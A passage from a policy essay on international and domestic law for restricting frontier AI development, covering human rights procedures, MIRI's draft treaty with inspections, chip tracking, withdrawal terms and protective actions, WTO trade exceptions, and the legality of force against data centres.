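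The physicists did this voluntarily. A compulsory system would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think a government could defend it only by showing that publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. An ordinary paper on cheaper training wouldn't meet that standard, though complete instructions for building superintelligence might. They think a licensing system for models would be easier to defend.

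#### The AI agents

AI agents have little claim to protection. Mark and Scher think American courts are unlikely to give AI systems speech rights of their own, and Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people.

But the people who use the agents still have rights, and a monitoring program has to read what they write to find forbidden research, even though most of them will be doing something else. Running a model takes few chips, so Scher thinks monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. A milder rule could apply only to customers who run thousands of agents at once, since a student who asks a chatbot to fix some training code is no threat. This rule would miss small secret projects but leave most people's messages alone.

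### Whether human rights law comes too late

Most rights-based rules apply when somebody uses a system on somebody else. By then, an uncontrollable model would already exist, and no court could repair the damage. Druzin and colleagues similarly complain that existing AI regulation deals piecemeal with problems such as privacy and consumer safety and does not address extinction.

The right to life can require licensing and testing of AI systems before anyone dies, but it can't require a ban over a small and disputed risk.

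In General Comment 25, the UN committee lists the development of dangerous technologies, such as autonomous weapons, among the gravest risks connected with science, and says that states should promote multilateral agreements to prevent such risks "from materializing". This is only a recommendation, and it doesn't specify what the agreements should prohibit, but it makes it hard to argue that human rights law can justify restrictions only after someone has been harmed.

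Rights law also has the advantage that governments have already accepted much of it. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and about 80% of countries have ratified four or more, according to figures that Alexander and Simon cite. No comparable treaties exist on catastrophic risk from AI.

Acting late is often sensible. If a hiring program turns out to discriminate, the employer can switch it off and compensate the applicants, and regulators will know what went wrong. Banning the development of such programs would have prevented the harm, but it would also have stopped developers from building fair ones. The objection to acting late is strongest against relying on privacy or equality to prevent irreversible harm.

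### Whether catastrophic risk has a limit

The opposite worry is that the catastrophic-risk ground could justify almost any restriction. A cap on training compute leads to limits on research, because better methods let developers train more capable models within the cap. Scher cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods in two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and knows of no reliable way to find all clusters of that size. A government determined to control such research would have a reason to monitor every small cluster, then every AI researcher, and eventually home computers.

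If a restriction's benefits only had to outweigh its burden, the government could nearly always justify it. Reducing the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives in expectation, which seems to outweigh the privacy of a few thousand researchers. Scher, who works at MIRI and supports restrictions, acknowledges that governments could misuse the methods for political repression and to suppress legitimate research.

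The other steps of the proportionality test provide some protection, because they don't depend on multiplying small probabilities by 8 billion. A government would have to show that a measure works and that no milder measure would be enough. Screening staff with lie detectors would probably fail the first requirement, since scientists have not established that it is reliable. Protecting whistleblowers is much less intrusive, and Scher expects it to be among the best ways of finding secret projects. Under General Comment 34, freedom must also remain the rule and restriction the exception. A list of forbidden research topics can respect this, but a rule that lets chips run only approved models seems closer to making restriction the rule.

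#### Expiry dates and review

An expiry date would make governments justify the restrictions again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a treaty with a compute cap end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

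The treaties on illegal drugs show why review matters. The UN committee complains that these treaties obstruct research on some substances that governments classified as harmful on weak evidence, and it therefore wants states to review such restrictions regularly. Cannabis, for example, can help treat certain kinds of epilepsy, but a 1961 treaty put it in the strictest category, and the UN's drug commission removed it only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25.

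An expiry date also has a weakness, because the danger may outlast the treaty. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to end could spend the last months preparing for a larger effort. MIRI's draft avoids this by having no end date, only a review conference every three years. If the United States and China disagreed about whether AI had become safe, the limits would stay in place.

States could combine the two approaches by letting limits on publishing lapse unless governments renewed them, and keeping the training cap until governments lifted it. The publishing limits would lapse by default because they restrict speech and depend on the weakest evidence. Nobody could recall papers published after a lapse, so governments would have to decide on renewal well before the deadline.

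Reviews could also give the public a say. A United Nations report treats taking part in decisions about science as part of the right to science, and the economic and social rights committee wants society to decide openly whether controversial risks are acceptable. MIRI's draft would make this difficult because it keeps the details of the technical body's model tests secret by default.

#### Narrow exemptions and limits based on ability

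Exemptions can make a wide restriction less burdensome, but they should depend on how dangerous the exempted systems are. Exempting programs that read X-rays would add little risk, but exempting anything with a medical purpose would be too broad, as the biology model shows. Prohibiting all research on how to control AI would be self-defeating, because that research might eventually make the restrictions unnecessary. Some of it also makes models more capable, and for that work confidential review before publication is a reasonable compromise, as long as the reviewers have a deadline and the researcher can appeal.

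Finke also considers having states prohibit only models with certain abilities, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out cyberattacks above a certain level of skill. This would give the catastrophic-risk ground the natural limit it lacks, because a harmless model would be legal whatever its size, and the rule would not need an expiry date. However, no test of these abilities is yet reliable enough to stop a developer from cheating, so Finke prefers a limit that inspectors can check, along with conditions for relaxing it.

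## Inspection, complaints and withdrawal among states that join

Suppose the United States and China both join a treaty that caps AI training, and American analysts suspect that China is hiding a data centre. If the treaty were modelled on arms control, the United States could ask to inspect the data centre, and it might be free to stop complying if China had cheated. The United States could instead complain to a committee of experts if the treaty were modelled on human rights law, but it would have to keep complying whatever China had done.

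### Duties to rivals and duties to people

Each state in an arms control treaty gives up a weapon because its rivals do the same, so it wants to check that they have. Article 60 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties accounts for this reciprocity by letting a party suspend a treaty for itself, without the others' agreement, if another party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". The suspending party must normally notify the others first and give them three months to object, or less if the matter is especially urgent.

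Human rights duties are owed to people, and the most basic ones also to all other states. If France began torturing prisoners, prisoners in Germany would still have their right not to be tortured. For this reason, Article 60(5) bars states from suspending humanitarian protections in response to another state's breach. Most lawyers think it covers human rights treaties.

The two kinds of treaty also differ in who notices a violation. People beaten by the police know it happened, so a human rights treaty can leave much of the monitoring to victims and their lawyers. A secret training run that produces a dangerous model puts everyone at risk, but only the people in the data centre know about it. A treaty on training therefore needs inspectors, whether it is based on human rights or catastrophic risk.

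Reciprocity is a poor response to a violation that risks extinction. If China secretly enlarged its nuclear arsenal, the United States could restore the balance by building more missiles. But copying a secret Chinese project that trained a model nobody could control would increase the risk of extinction. Two independent projects that each carry a 10% risk carry a 19% risk together. Scher and colleagues call such a race "lose-lose", and a government that agreed would want to stop the Chinese project rather than match it.

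A government that expected to control its own superintelligence would worry more about a rival building one first, and would want to be released from the treaty as soon as a rival cheated. Negotiators can't know which view a future president will hold, so they would be unwise to rely on the preamble to keep any state in the treaty.

### What human rights bodies could do about a secret training run

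A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of top speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about nine and a half months. The table shows which human rights procedures can be used against the two leading AI powers and how long they take.

| Procedure | Open against the United States? | Open against China? | What it could produce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Yes | Only for Hong Kong and Macao | Questions and recommendations | The last two US reviews were over nine years apart |
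| Individual complaint under the same Covenant | No | No | A finding and a request for remedies | Three years in *Billy* |
| Complaint by another state under the same Covenant | Yes | Only for Hong Kong and Macao | Mediation and a report | About 18 months |
| Complaint by another state under the racial discrimination convention | Yes | Yes | Conciliation, but only about racial discrimination | Six years in a Palestinian complaint against Israel |
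| Petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Yes | No | Recommendations | Usually years |
| European Court of Human Rights | No | No | A binding judgment against a European state | Over three years in *KlimaSeniorinnen* |

None of these would stop a three-day run, and only an emergency order could be expected to stop one that lasted nine months.

Periodic review is the most widely accepted procedure but the least useful here. A government reports on its own record, the UN Human Rights Committee questions its officials, and campaigners submit reports too. A government hiding a data centre would be very unlikely to disclose it. The Committee could still ask why a country had no licensing law for frontier AI, which might do some good over a decade.

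#### Complaints by individuals

Individuals can complain to the Committee only about states that have joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. The official list in the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* has 116 parties, not including the United States or China. Article 8 of the Protocol, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, requires a state to ratify the Covenant first, so China cannot join until it does.

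France, Germany, Canada and South Korea are on the list, so their AI policies are open to challenge. Britain is not on it, so a British resident who objected to a training run with a disputed 1% risk would have to go to the European Court, although the UN committee's test is easier to meet. French and German residents can choose between the two, but both governments bar the UN committee from hearing a case that another international body has already considered.

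If a complainant won, the Committee could ask the state to pay compensation or change its law. Its findings are not strictly binding, and it has no power to enter a data centre.

The European Court can move much faster in an emergency. In June 2022 its order stopped Britain from deporting an asylum seeker to Rwanda on the evening the plane was due to leave. But it makes such orders only when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, in practice usually a named person about to be deported. Somebody would also have to find out about the training run in time.

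#### Complaints by states

According to the *United States of America Ratification History*, the United States accepted Article 41 of the Covenant, the inter-state complaints procedure, on the day it ratified the Covenant in 1992. Any other state that has accepted Article 41 could therefore complain that the United States was failing to protect Americans from dangerous AI, without having to show any injury to itself.

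The Article 41 procedure is slow, and it never produces a ruling on whether a state broke the Covenant. The accused state has three months to reply. If the two governments haven't settled the matter after six months, either can take it to the Committee, which has another twelve months to mediate and write a report. If mediation fails, the report covers only the facts and the two sides' arguments. No state is known to have used the procedure, probably because governments don't want to provoke complaints against themselves.

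The UN Human Rights Council (2018) listed China as having accepted Article 41 for Hong Kong and Macao but not for the mainland. In theory, a foreign government could complain about a secret training run in Hong Kong but not about one across the border in Shenzhen.

Only one UN procedure for complaints between states seems to cover both the United States and all of China. It falls under the convention on racial discrimination, to which both countries are parties. FIDH's *Human Rights mechanisms and competence of treaty bodies* explains that the procedure applies to every party. A government could use it if an AI system sorted people by race, but could hardly use it against a training run.

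#### The Inter-American Commission and prison visits

Anyone can petition the Inter-American Commission about the United States, even though the country never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The Commission can only make recommendations, which the US government does not regard as binding. In 2005 a group of Inuit asked the Commission to find that American greenhouse gas emissions violated their rights. The following year the Commission declined to take up the petition, saying it had too little information to judge whether there was a violation. People who feared extinction by AI could point to even less harm.

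Some UN human rights committees can open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, provided the state has recognised that power, according to Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China*. China has refused to recognise it for torture. More than 90 states have gone further by joining an additional treaty on torture that lets international inspectors visit their prisons unannounced. Governments agreed to this because torture happens in secret and prisoners often can't complain. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre, so a rights-based AI treaty could have inspectors if states wanted them. But neither the United States nor China has joined the treaty on prison visits, which suggests they may not join a stricter one.

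### The California lawsuit

People in the United States who want a court to stop AI development have to rely on domestic law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, but relies on California's laws against unfair business practices.

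The plaintiffs are making a catastrophic-risk argument under a law that people mostly use against things like misleading advertising. This has advantages over a complaint to the UN. The defendants are the companies themselves, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain internal documents, and a judge who agreed with them could order the companies to stop.

They will find it hard to get that far because, since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under its main unfair competition law to have lost money or property through the practice they complain about. Fear of being killed by a future model would not meet this requirement by itself. But the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff time to respond to a threat, which may help Public Citizen.

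Even a complete victory in court would bind only five American groups of companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba could carry on, and the court would have no inspectors in China to check on them. This is a serious limitation if a halt is worth having only when everyone halts, but it matters less if the five American groups are creating most of the danger.

### Inspections under MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft takes the arms control approach, and its deadlines are in hours and days. Suppose American satellites photograph a Chinese warehouse with suspiciously large power lines. Under Articles X and XI, the dispute would go like this:

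1. The United States notifies China, which must acknowledge the inquiry within 36 hours and explain the warehouse within five days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site.
3. If the Council agrees, China has 24 hours to open the warehouse. In the meantime foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
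4. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make China give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Inspectors could be inside about a week after the first inquiry. That would be too late to stop the three-day run, though they might still find the chips and the model. They would have plenty of time to interrupt the longer run.

#### The veto

The second step is the weak point, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. China could therefore block the inspection of its own warehouse, and the United States could do the same. MIRI describes consensus as the general rule for the Council's work, so the accused country could presumably also veto a finding of guilt.

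Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which handles the problem much better. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against them within twelve hours. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It was also better in this respect, because a simple majority of its fifteen-member council could approve an inspection.

Reversing the rule would be easy to draft, but it might be hard to get the United States and China to sign. Even the stronger rule has limits, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. Publicly accusing another government is politically risky, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

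The veto would do less damage if both countries could find out what they needed in other ways. The draft bars each state from interfering with the others' satellites and similar means of surveillance, and from hiding its activities from them. The United States and China would also each run their own verification programme. Vetoing an inspection would be some evidence of a violation, because a country with nothing to hide at a site has little reason to keep inspectors out.

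#### Tracking chips

Most inspections would not depend on an accusation. Inspectors would follow AI chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop producing AI chips.

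Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras in the data centre, measure how much power the chips used, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They might also require slow cables between chips to hinder training, which needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025.

If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner. Human rights law would rarely accept that for a restriction on people, but it is easier to defend for hardware.

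Military data centres are harder to inspect. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, because intelligence agencies won't want foreign inspectors there. But a military site is also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues accept that differences in treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

They also admit that intelligence services may be unable to see inside such places, which is why the draft relies so heavily on whistleblowers. An engineer on a secret project might fear the model too. The draft protects whistleblowers more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, since the treaty does not shield informants from their own governments. The draft does not pay whistleblowers, because governments might see payment as bribing their citizens to defect.

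### Leaving the treaty

A state could leave MIRI's treaty on twelve months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often have a clause like this. Unusually, the state would first have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so it would leave without the means of building superintelligence.

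Scher and colleagues say they found no clear precedent for such a strict exit. A government planning to race for superintelligence would have strong reasons to keep its chips and ignore the clause. The treaty therefore aims to limit the chips and chip-making equipment a state would have if it left. Its Council may cap yearly chip production, and equipment sales between members need stricter approval than chip sales because a factory stays useful for many more years.

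The commentary also suggests more drastic options. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Each government would have to trust that nobody would use the switch in an ordinary political crisis, and hospitals and banks that ran AI on those chips would be at risk if somebody did.

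#### Why the Covenant has no exit

States cannot leave the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26*. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows states to leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

The Committee rejects both possibilities. The drafters let states withdraw from the Optional Protocol and from the inter-state complaints procedure, so they can't have forgotten about withdrawal. The Covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them even if the government changes or the country breaks up, so the Covenant isn't a temporary bargain between governments.

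North Korea prompted this comment by announcing in August 1997 that it was leaving the Covenant. The UN Secretary-General took the view that it could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea in a sense gave in, because it later submitted another report on its human rights record. Yet a UN inquiry found in 2014 that its government was committing crimes against humanity. Its continuing membership gives other states a legal basis for criticism but has done very little for North Koreans.

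A government can also leave the complaints procedure and remain in the Covenant, and leaving takes only three months. Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Belarus have left the Optional Protocol, which sets up the procedure. Trinidad and Tobago first left and rejoined to exclude complaints from prisoners sentenced to death. Denmark objected that this was a way around the rules, and Trinidad and Tobago later left altogether. A government that expected to lose a case about AI could also leave. It would remain permanently bound by the Covenant, but individuals could no longer ask the Committee to enforce its duty.

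Other human rights treaties let states leave. The racial discrimination convention expressly allows withdrawal, and a government can leave the European Convention on Human Rights on six months' notice. Negotiators who wanted a permanent AI treaty would have to omit the withdrawal clause deliberately, whatever legal ground they chose, and they might well lose some signatories by doing so.

### Two treaties on nuclear weapons

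States have made treaties about nuclear weapons for both kinds of reason, so they allow a rough comparison. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is mainly about security, while the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is mainly about what the weapons do to people. The 2017 treaty's preamble refers to human rights law as well as the laws of war.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Prohibition treaty |
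|---|---|---|
| Members | 191 | 74 in late 2025 |
| Nuclear-armed members | The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | None |
| Who may have the weapons | Those five | Nobody |
| Inspections | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors in states without the weapons | Relies on the same inspectors, with no agency yet chosen to oversee disarmament |
| Notice of withdrawal | 3 months | 12 months, and longer during an armed conflict |

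The figure of 191 usually includes North Korea, because the other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. Its case shows that inspections can detect a possible violation but can't force a state to cooperate or stay in the treaty. In the early 1990s the IAEA found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared, and asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, revived it in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

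Inspectors detected the problem in North Korea more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test. That was ample warning, but there was no way to make North Korea stop. A secret AI project might give only a few months' warning, so a treaty would need to have a response ready within that time.

The two treaties differ in much more than their grounds, so the table doesn't establish that security treaties attract powerful states and humanitarian ones don't. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons and offered everyone else access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty and wrote much of it together. The prohibition treaty, which is half a century younger, requires its members to give up every nuclear weapon. No NATO country has joined it, since NATO relies on American nuclear weapons.

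Treaties on other weapons suggest that the legal ground for a restriction matters less than it seems. The Biological Weapons Convention uses moral language, describing the use of such weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Nearly every state has joined it, including the five recognised nuclear powers, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention also appeals to the good of all mankind, but it has inspectors, as well as 193 members.

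MIRI's treaty would forbid superintelligence to everyone, as the prohibition treaty forbids nuclear weapons. It has the advantage that no country has a superintelligence to give up. But the United States and China would have to stop projects that they expect to make them richer and stronger, so they would give up more than most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. They would probably join only if each saw the other's project as a danger to itself, and would then want inspections even if the preamble mentioned only human rights.

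Even when a treaty has humanitarian aims, governments still consider whether their rivals are bound by it. The 1997 treaty against landmines grew out of concern for the civilians they maim. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

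## Trade measures and force against states that stay out

A government that fears a rival outside a treaty can leave the treaty, as Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty, or press the rival to comply. Pressing the rival is legally difficult because, under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, a state outside a treaty takes on its obligations only by expressly accepting them in writing. Members therefore need some other legal basis for coercing an outsider.

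A treaty to prevent extinction needs measures against states that stay out much more than a human rights treaty does. A ban on scanning faces still protects people in the countries that adopt it, but a ban on superintelligence protects hardly anyone if one capable state keeps developing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that if advanced AI were legal only in Iceland, data centres there could still produce the superintelligence that killed everyone.

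The drafts would therefore put pressure on outsiders from the start. In the earlier draft, from If Anyone Builds It, only members may own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and the agency would normally refuse permission to sell AI chips to anyone else. Selling outsiders other advanced chips, including phone processors, would also need permission.

### A chip embargo under trade law

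Suppose the United Arab Emirates (UAE) stays out of the treaty and licenses a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with outside testers and the power to stop it. The United States and Taiwan respond by banning chip sales to the UAE. All three belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids export bans. The embargo needs an exception, and the best one depends on why the members want to stop the run. (If the outsider were Iran or North Korea, the question wouldn't arise, because neither belongs to the WTO.)

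#### Health and public morals

Article XX of the GATT permits measures necessary to protect human life, human health or public morals, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position.

The most helpful health case is *EC–Asbestos* (2001), in which Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, arguing that France could allow controlled use instead. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because France had chosen to halt the risk and controlled use would let some of it continue. On this reasoning, the United States would not have to accept the UAE's testing as a substitute for a ban. But nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer. Although WTO judges let governments rely on respectable minority views in science, the United States would still need evidence that the training run was dangerous.

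The public morals exception better fits a rights-based embargo, such as one on chips for a system that scores citizens. WTO judges give governments wide freedom to define public morals. In *US–Gambling* (2005) they accepted that a ban on online betting could protect public morals. That case fell under the agreement on services, which has almost identical wording and would also cover a refusal to sell AI services. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014) they accepted the EU's moral objection to cruel seal hunting.

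The United States and the EU still lost on even-handedness. American law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, and the EU's exemption for Inuit hunters helped Greenland much more than Canada. A government that refused to sell chips to the UAE over social scoring, but sold them to an ally with the same system, would probably lose too.

Since 2006 the EU has banned exports of equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture, such as electric chairs, and it cites public morals as one reason. This ban is easier to defend than a chip embargo because chips also have legitimate uses, for example in hospitals.

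An embargo meant to prevent human extinction would also have to be even-handed. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body objected to an American import ban that in effect required other countries to copy American rules for protecting sea turtles. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed different but equally effective rules. If the UAE stayed below the training cap and let inspectors in, treaty members would have trouble justifying a refusal to sell it chips just because it hadn't signed. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer handles this well by banning trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members but exempting those that can show they follow its rules.

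#### Essential security

Article XXI gives governments more discretion. A state may take any action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and it may treat some countries differently from others. But this applies only to trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms and military supplies, and action taken during "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers sanctions that the UN Security Council has ordered.

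In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that judges decide whether an emergency exists. The emergency must be something like armed conflict, a serious crisis between states or general instability. If one exists, the state has wide discretion, as long as its measures could plausibly protect its security. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014. The United States lost in 2022 when it tried to defend steel tariffs in the same way, though it maintains that each state may judge its own security interests.

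A licensed training run in Abu Dhabi is probably not an emergency by this standard. It might become one if the UAE announced that it was building a superintelligence and its neighbours mobilised. The military category would apply if the chips were going to the UAE's armed forces. Social scoring would rarely qualify, because a government can mistreat its own citizens without causing a crisis with other states.

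An embargo meant to prevent extinction could rely on the WTO's health exception now and on its security exception once there was a crisis, while an embargo based on human rights would usually have to rely on the morals exception. The security exception is the most convenient, but an honest safety measure that uses it looks just like an attempt to stay ahead of rivals. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American chip controls, which the United States defends on security grounds. A government that wanted outsiders to believe it cared about extinction would do better to use the health exception and accept its test of even-handedness.

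A defeat at the WTO might not end the embargo. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

### Countermeasures

Some sanctions, such as freezing a foreign central bank's assets, would ordinarily be illegal. They can become lawful as countermeasures, which respond to another state's earlier breach of international law. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply, and not involve force.

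The UAE didn't sign the treaty and so hasn't breached it. Its opponents would have to rely on a customary duty, probably the duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The UAE could reply that it licensed the training run, hired testers and kept the power to stop it, which may be all that due diligence requires. Countermeasures are therefore better suited to a reckless state outside the treaty than to a careful one, even if both exceed the treaty's cap.

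States also disagree about who may respond to a breach. An injured state may take countermeasures. Any state may complain about the breach of an obligation owed to all, but the International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states may go further, because it found too little practice to decide. Supporters of a wider right can point to the roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank reserves that Western governments froze after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although Russia had not attacked them. Opponents, including China and Russia, object that powerful countries would give themselves the power to judge breaches and enforce the law. A majority of the UN General Assembly regularly condemns unilateral coercive measures.

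The human-rights ground has a small advantage here. The International Court of Justice said in 1970 that protection from slavery and racial discrimination is owed to all states, so a distant state could at least complain if a government used AI to persecute a minority. Any duty concerning dangerous AI may lack that status, but a state that feared extinction could claim to be injured itself.

### Article XII of MIRI's draft

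Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty lets a member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the data centre.

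The table shows where the law stands on some of these measures, leaving aside any special agreement between the two states.

| Measure | Legal position against a state outside the treaty |
|---|---|
| Visa bans | Generally lawful without any special reason |
| Chip embargo | Lawful under a WTO exception, or if the target isn't a WTO member |
| Freezing a central bank's assets | Disputed without a Security Council decision or an earlier breach |
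| Corrupting a training run by hacking | Probably not force if nothing physical breaks, but many governments would call it a violation of sovereignty |
| Seizing chips from a foreign ship on the high seas | Normally needs consent from the country where the ship is registered, or a Security Council decision |
| Bombing a data centre | Needs self-defence or Security Council authorisation |

Article XII requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and must stop once the danger has passed. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

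The weakest part is that one member can decide alone to use force. It can bomb a suspicious warehouse in a member state without the consensus of the Executive Council, even though inspecting the same warehouse would require it. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

The trigger is also broad, since the draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, even one that costs only about a million dollars. The proportionality requirement should stop a member from bombing a university over such a run, but the member would itself judge what is proportionate.

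### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the only two accepted exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and says that self-defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive.

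Gill finds broad agreement that a state may strike first when there is clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. But lawyers must first ask whether the feared act would be an armed attack, as a Völkerrechtsblog discussion of the 2025 strikes on Iran explains. A nuclear strike would qualify. If a model escaped from a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, though, nobody in the UAE's government would have attacked anyone, and its members would probably be killed too.

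Self-defence is an awkward legal ground for MIRI because it fits a state's bid for dominance better than loss of control, which worries MIRI more. A state that planned to use an obedient superintelligence to disarm its rivals would be preparing something like an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues on this basis that threatening to sabotage a bid for total dominance is self-defence, in reply to RAND researchers who called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Loss of control is more like an accident at a badly run nuclear reactor, which can poison a neighbouring country but doesn't normally give that country a right to bomb the reactor.

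The closest precedent for bombing to limit the damage from an accident is probably the case of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial waters, to burn the leaking oil. The International Law Commission discusses the case under necessity, which excuses a state for breaking a rule when that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. But an abandoned wreck is very different from a data centre in another country, and the Commission does not let necessity excuse breaches of peremptory norms, which are widely thought to include the ban on aggressive force.

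#### Reactors in Iraq and Iran

Even if we treat superintelligence as a weapon, precedent offers little support for using force to stop a state from developing it. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Gill sees no sign that a right of "forcible counterproliferation" has emerged since then. He also thinks the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 were unlawful, partly because negotiations were still going on.

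Other lawyers defend Israel's strikes on Iran. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel responded lawfully to an imminent attack. Cohen and Shany, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, agree with critics that a state may not attack a weapons programme merely because of a future threat. They defend the strikes as a possible escalation of a war already under way. That argument would not justify attacking a peaceful country with a large data centre.

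Scher and colleagues list several precedents for Article XII, including the 2025 strikes and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These precedents show that governments sometimes take such actions, but they are poor evidence of a legal right to do so. Stuxnet is especially weak evidence because no government has officially claimed responsibility for it.

One could argue that the ban on force is weakening. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accuses the American government of no longer even pretending to comply with the law. Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026), in *Retaliatory sovereignty*, describe how claims of self-defence increasingly rest on predictions of risk. The law could change if enough states accepted such claims, but so far many governments have protested.

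#### The data centre as a target

A lawful reason for going to war would not make every data centre a lawful target. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike damaged a third in Bahrain. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps.

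Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre doesn't qualify just because someone once used it to train a model that an army later deployed. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the attacks likely war crimes.

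By this test, a company training a dangerous model for civilian customers might not be a lawful target, because the law of war has no category for civilian projects that endanger humanity. Under Article XII, members should also minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This standard is looser than the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive, however important the mission.

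### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council offers the clearest way to bind a state that stays out of a treaty. Under the Charter, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can act against a "threat to the peace" before any attack. It described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as such a threat in 2014. In 2004, it ordered all states, including those outside the relevant treaties, to adopt laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists.

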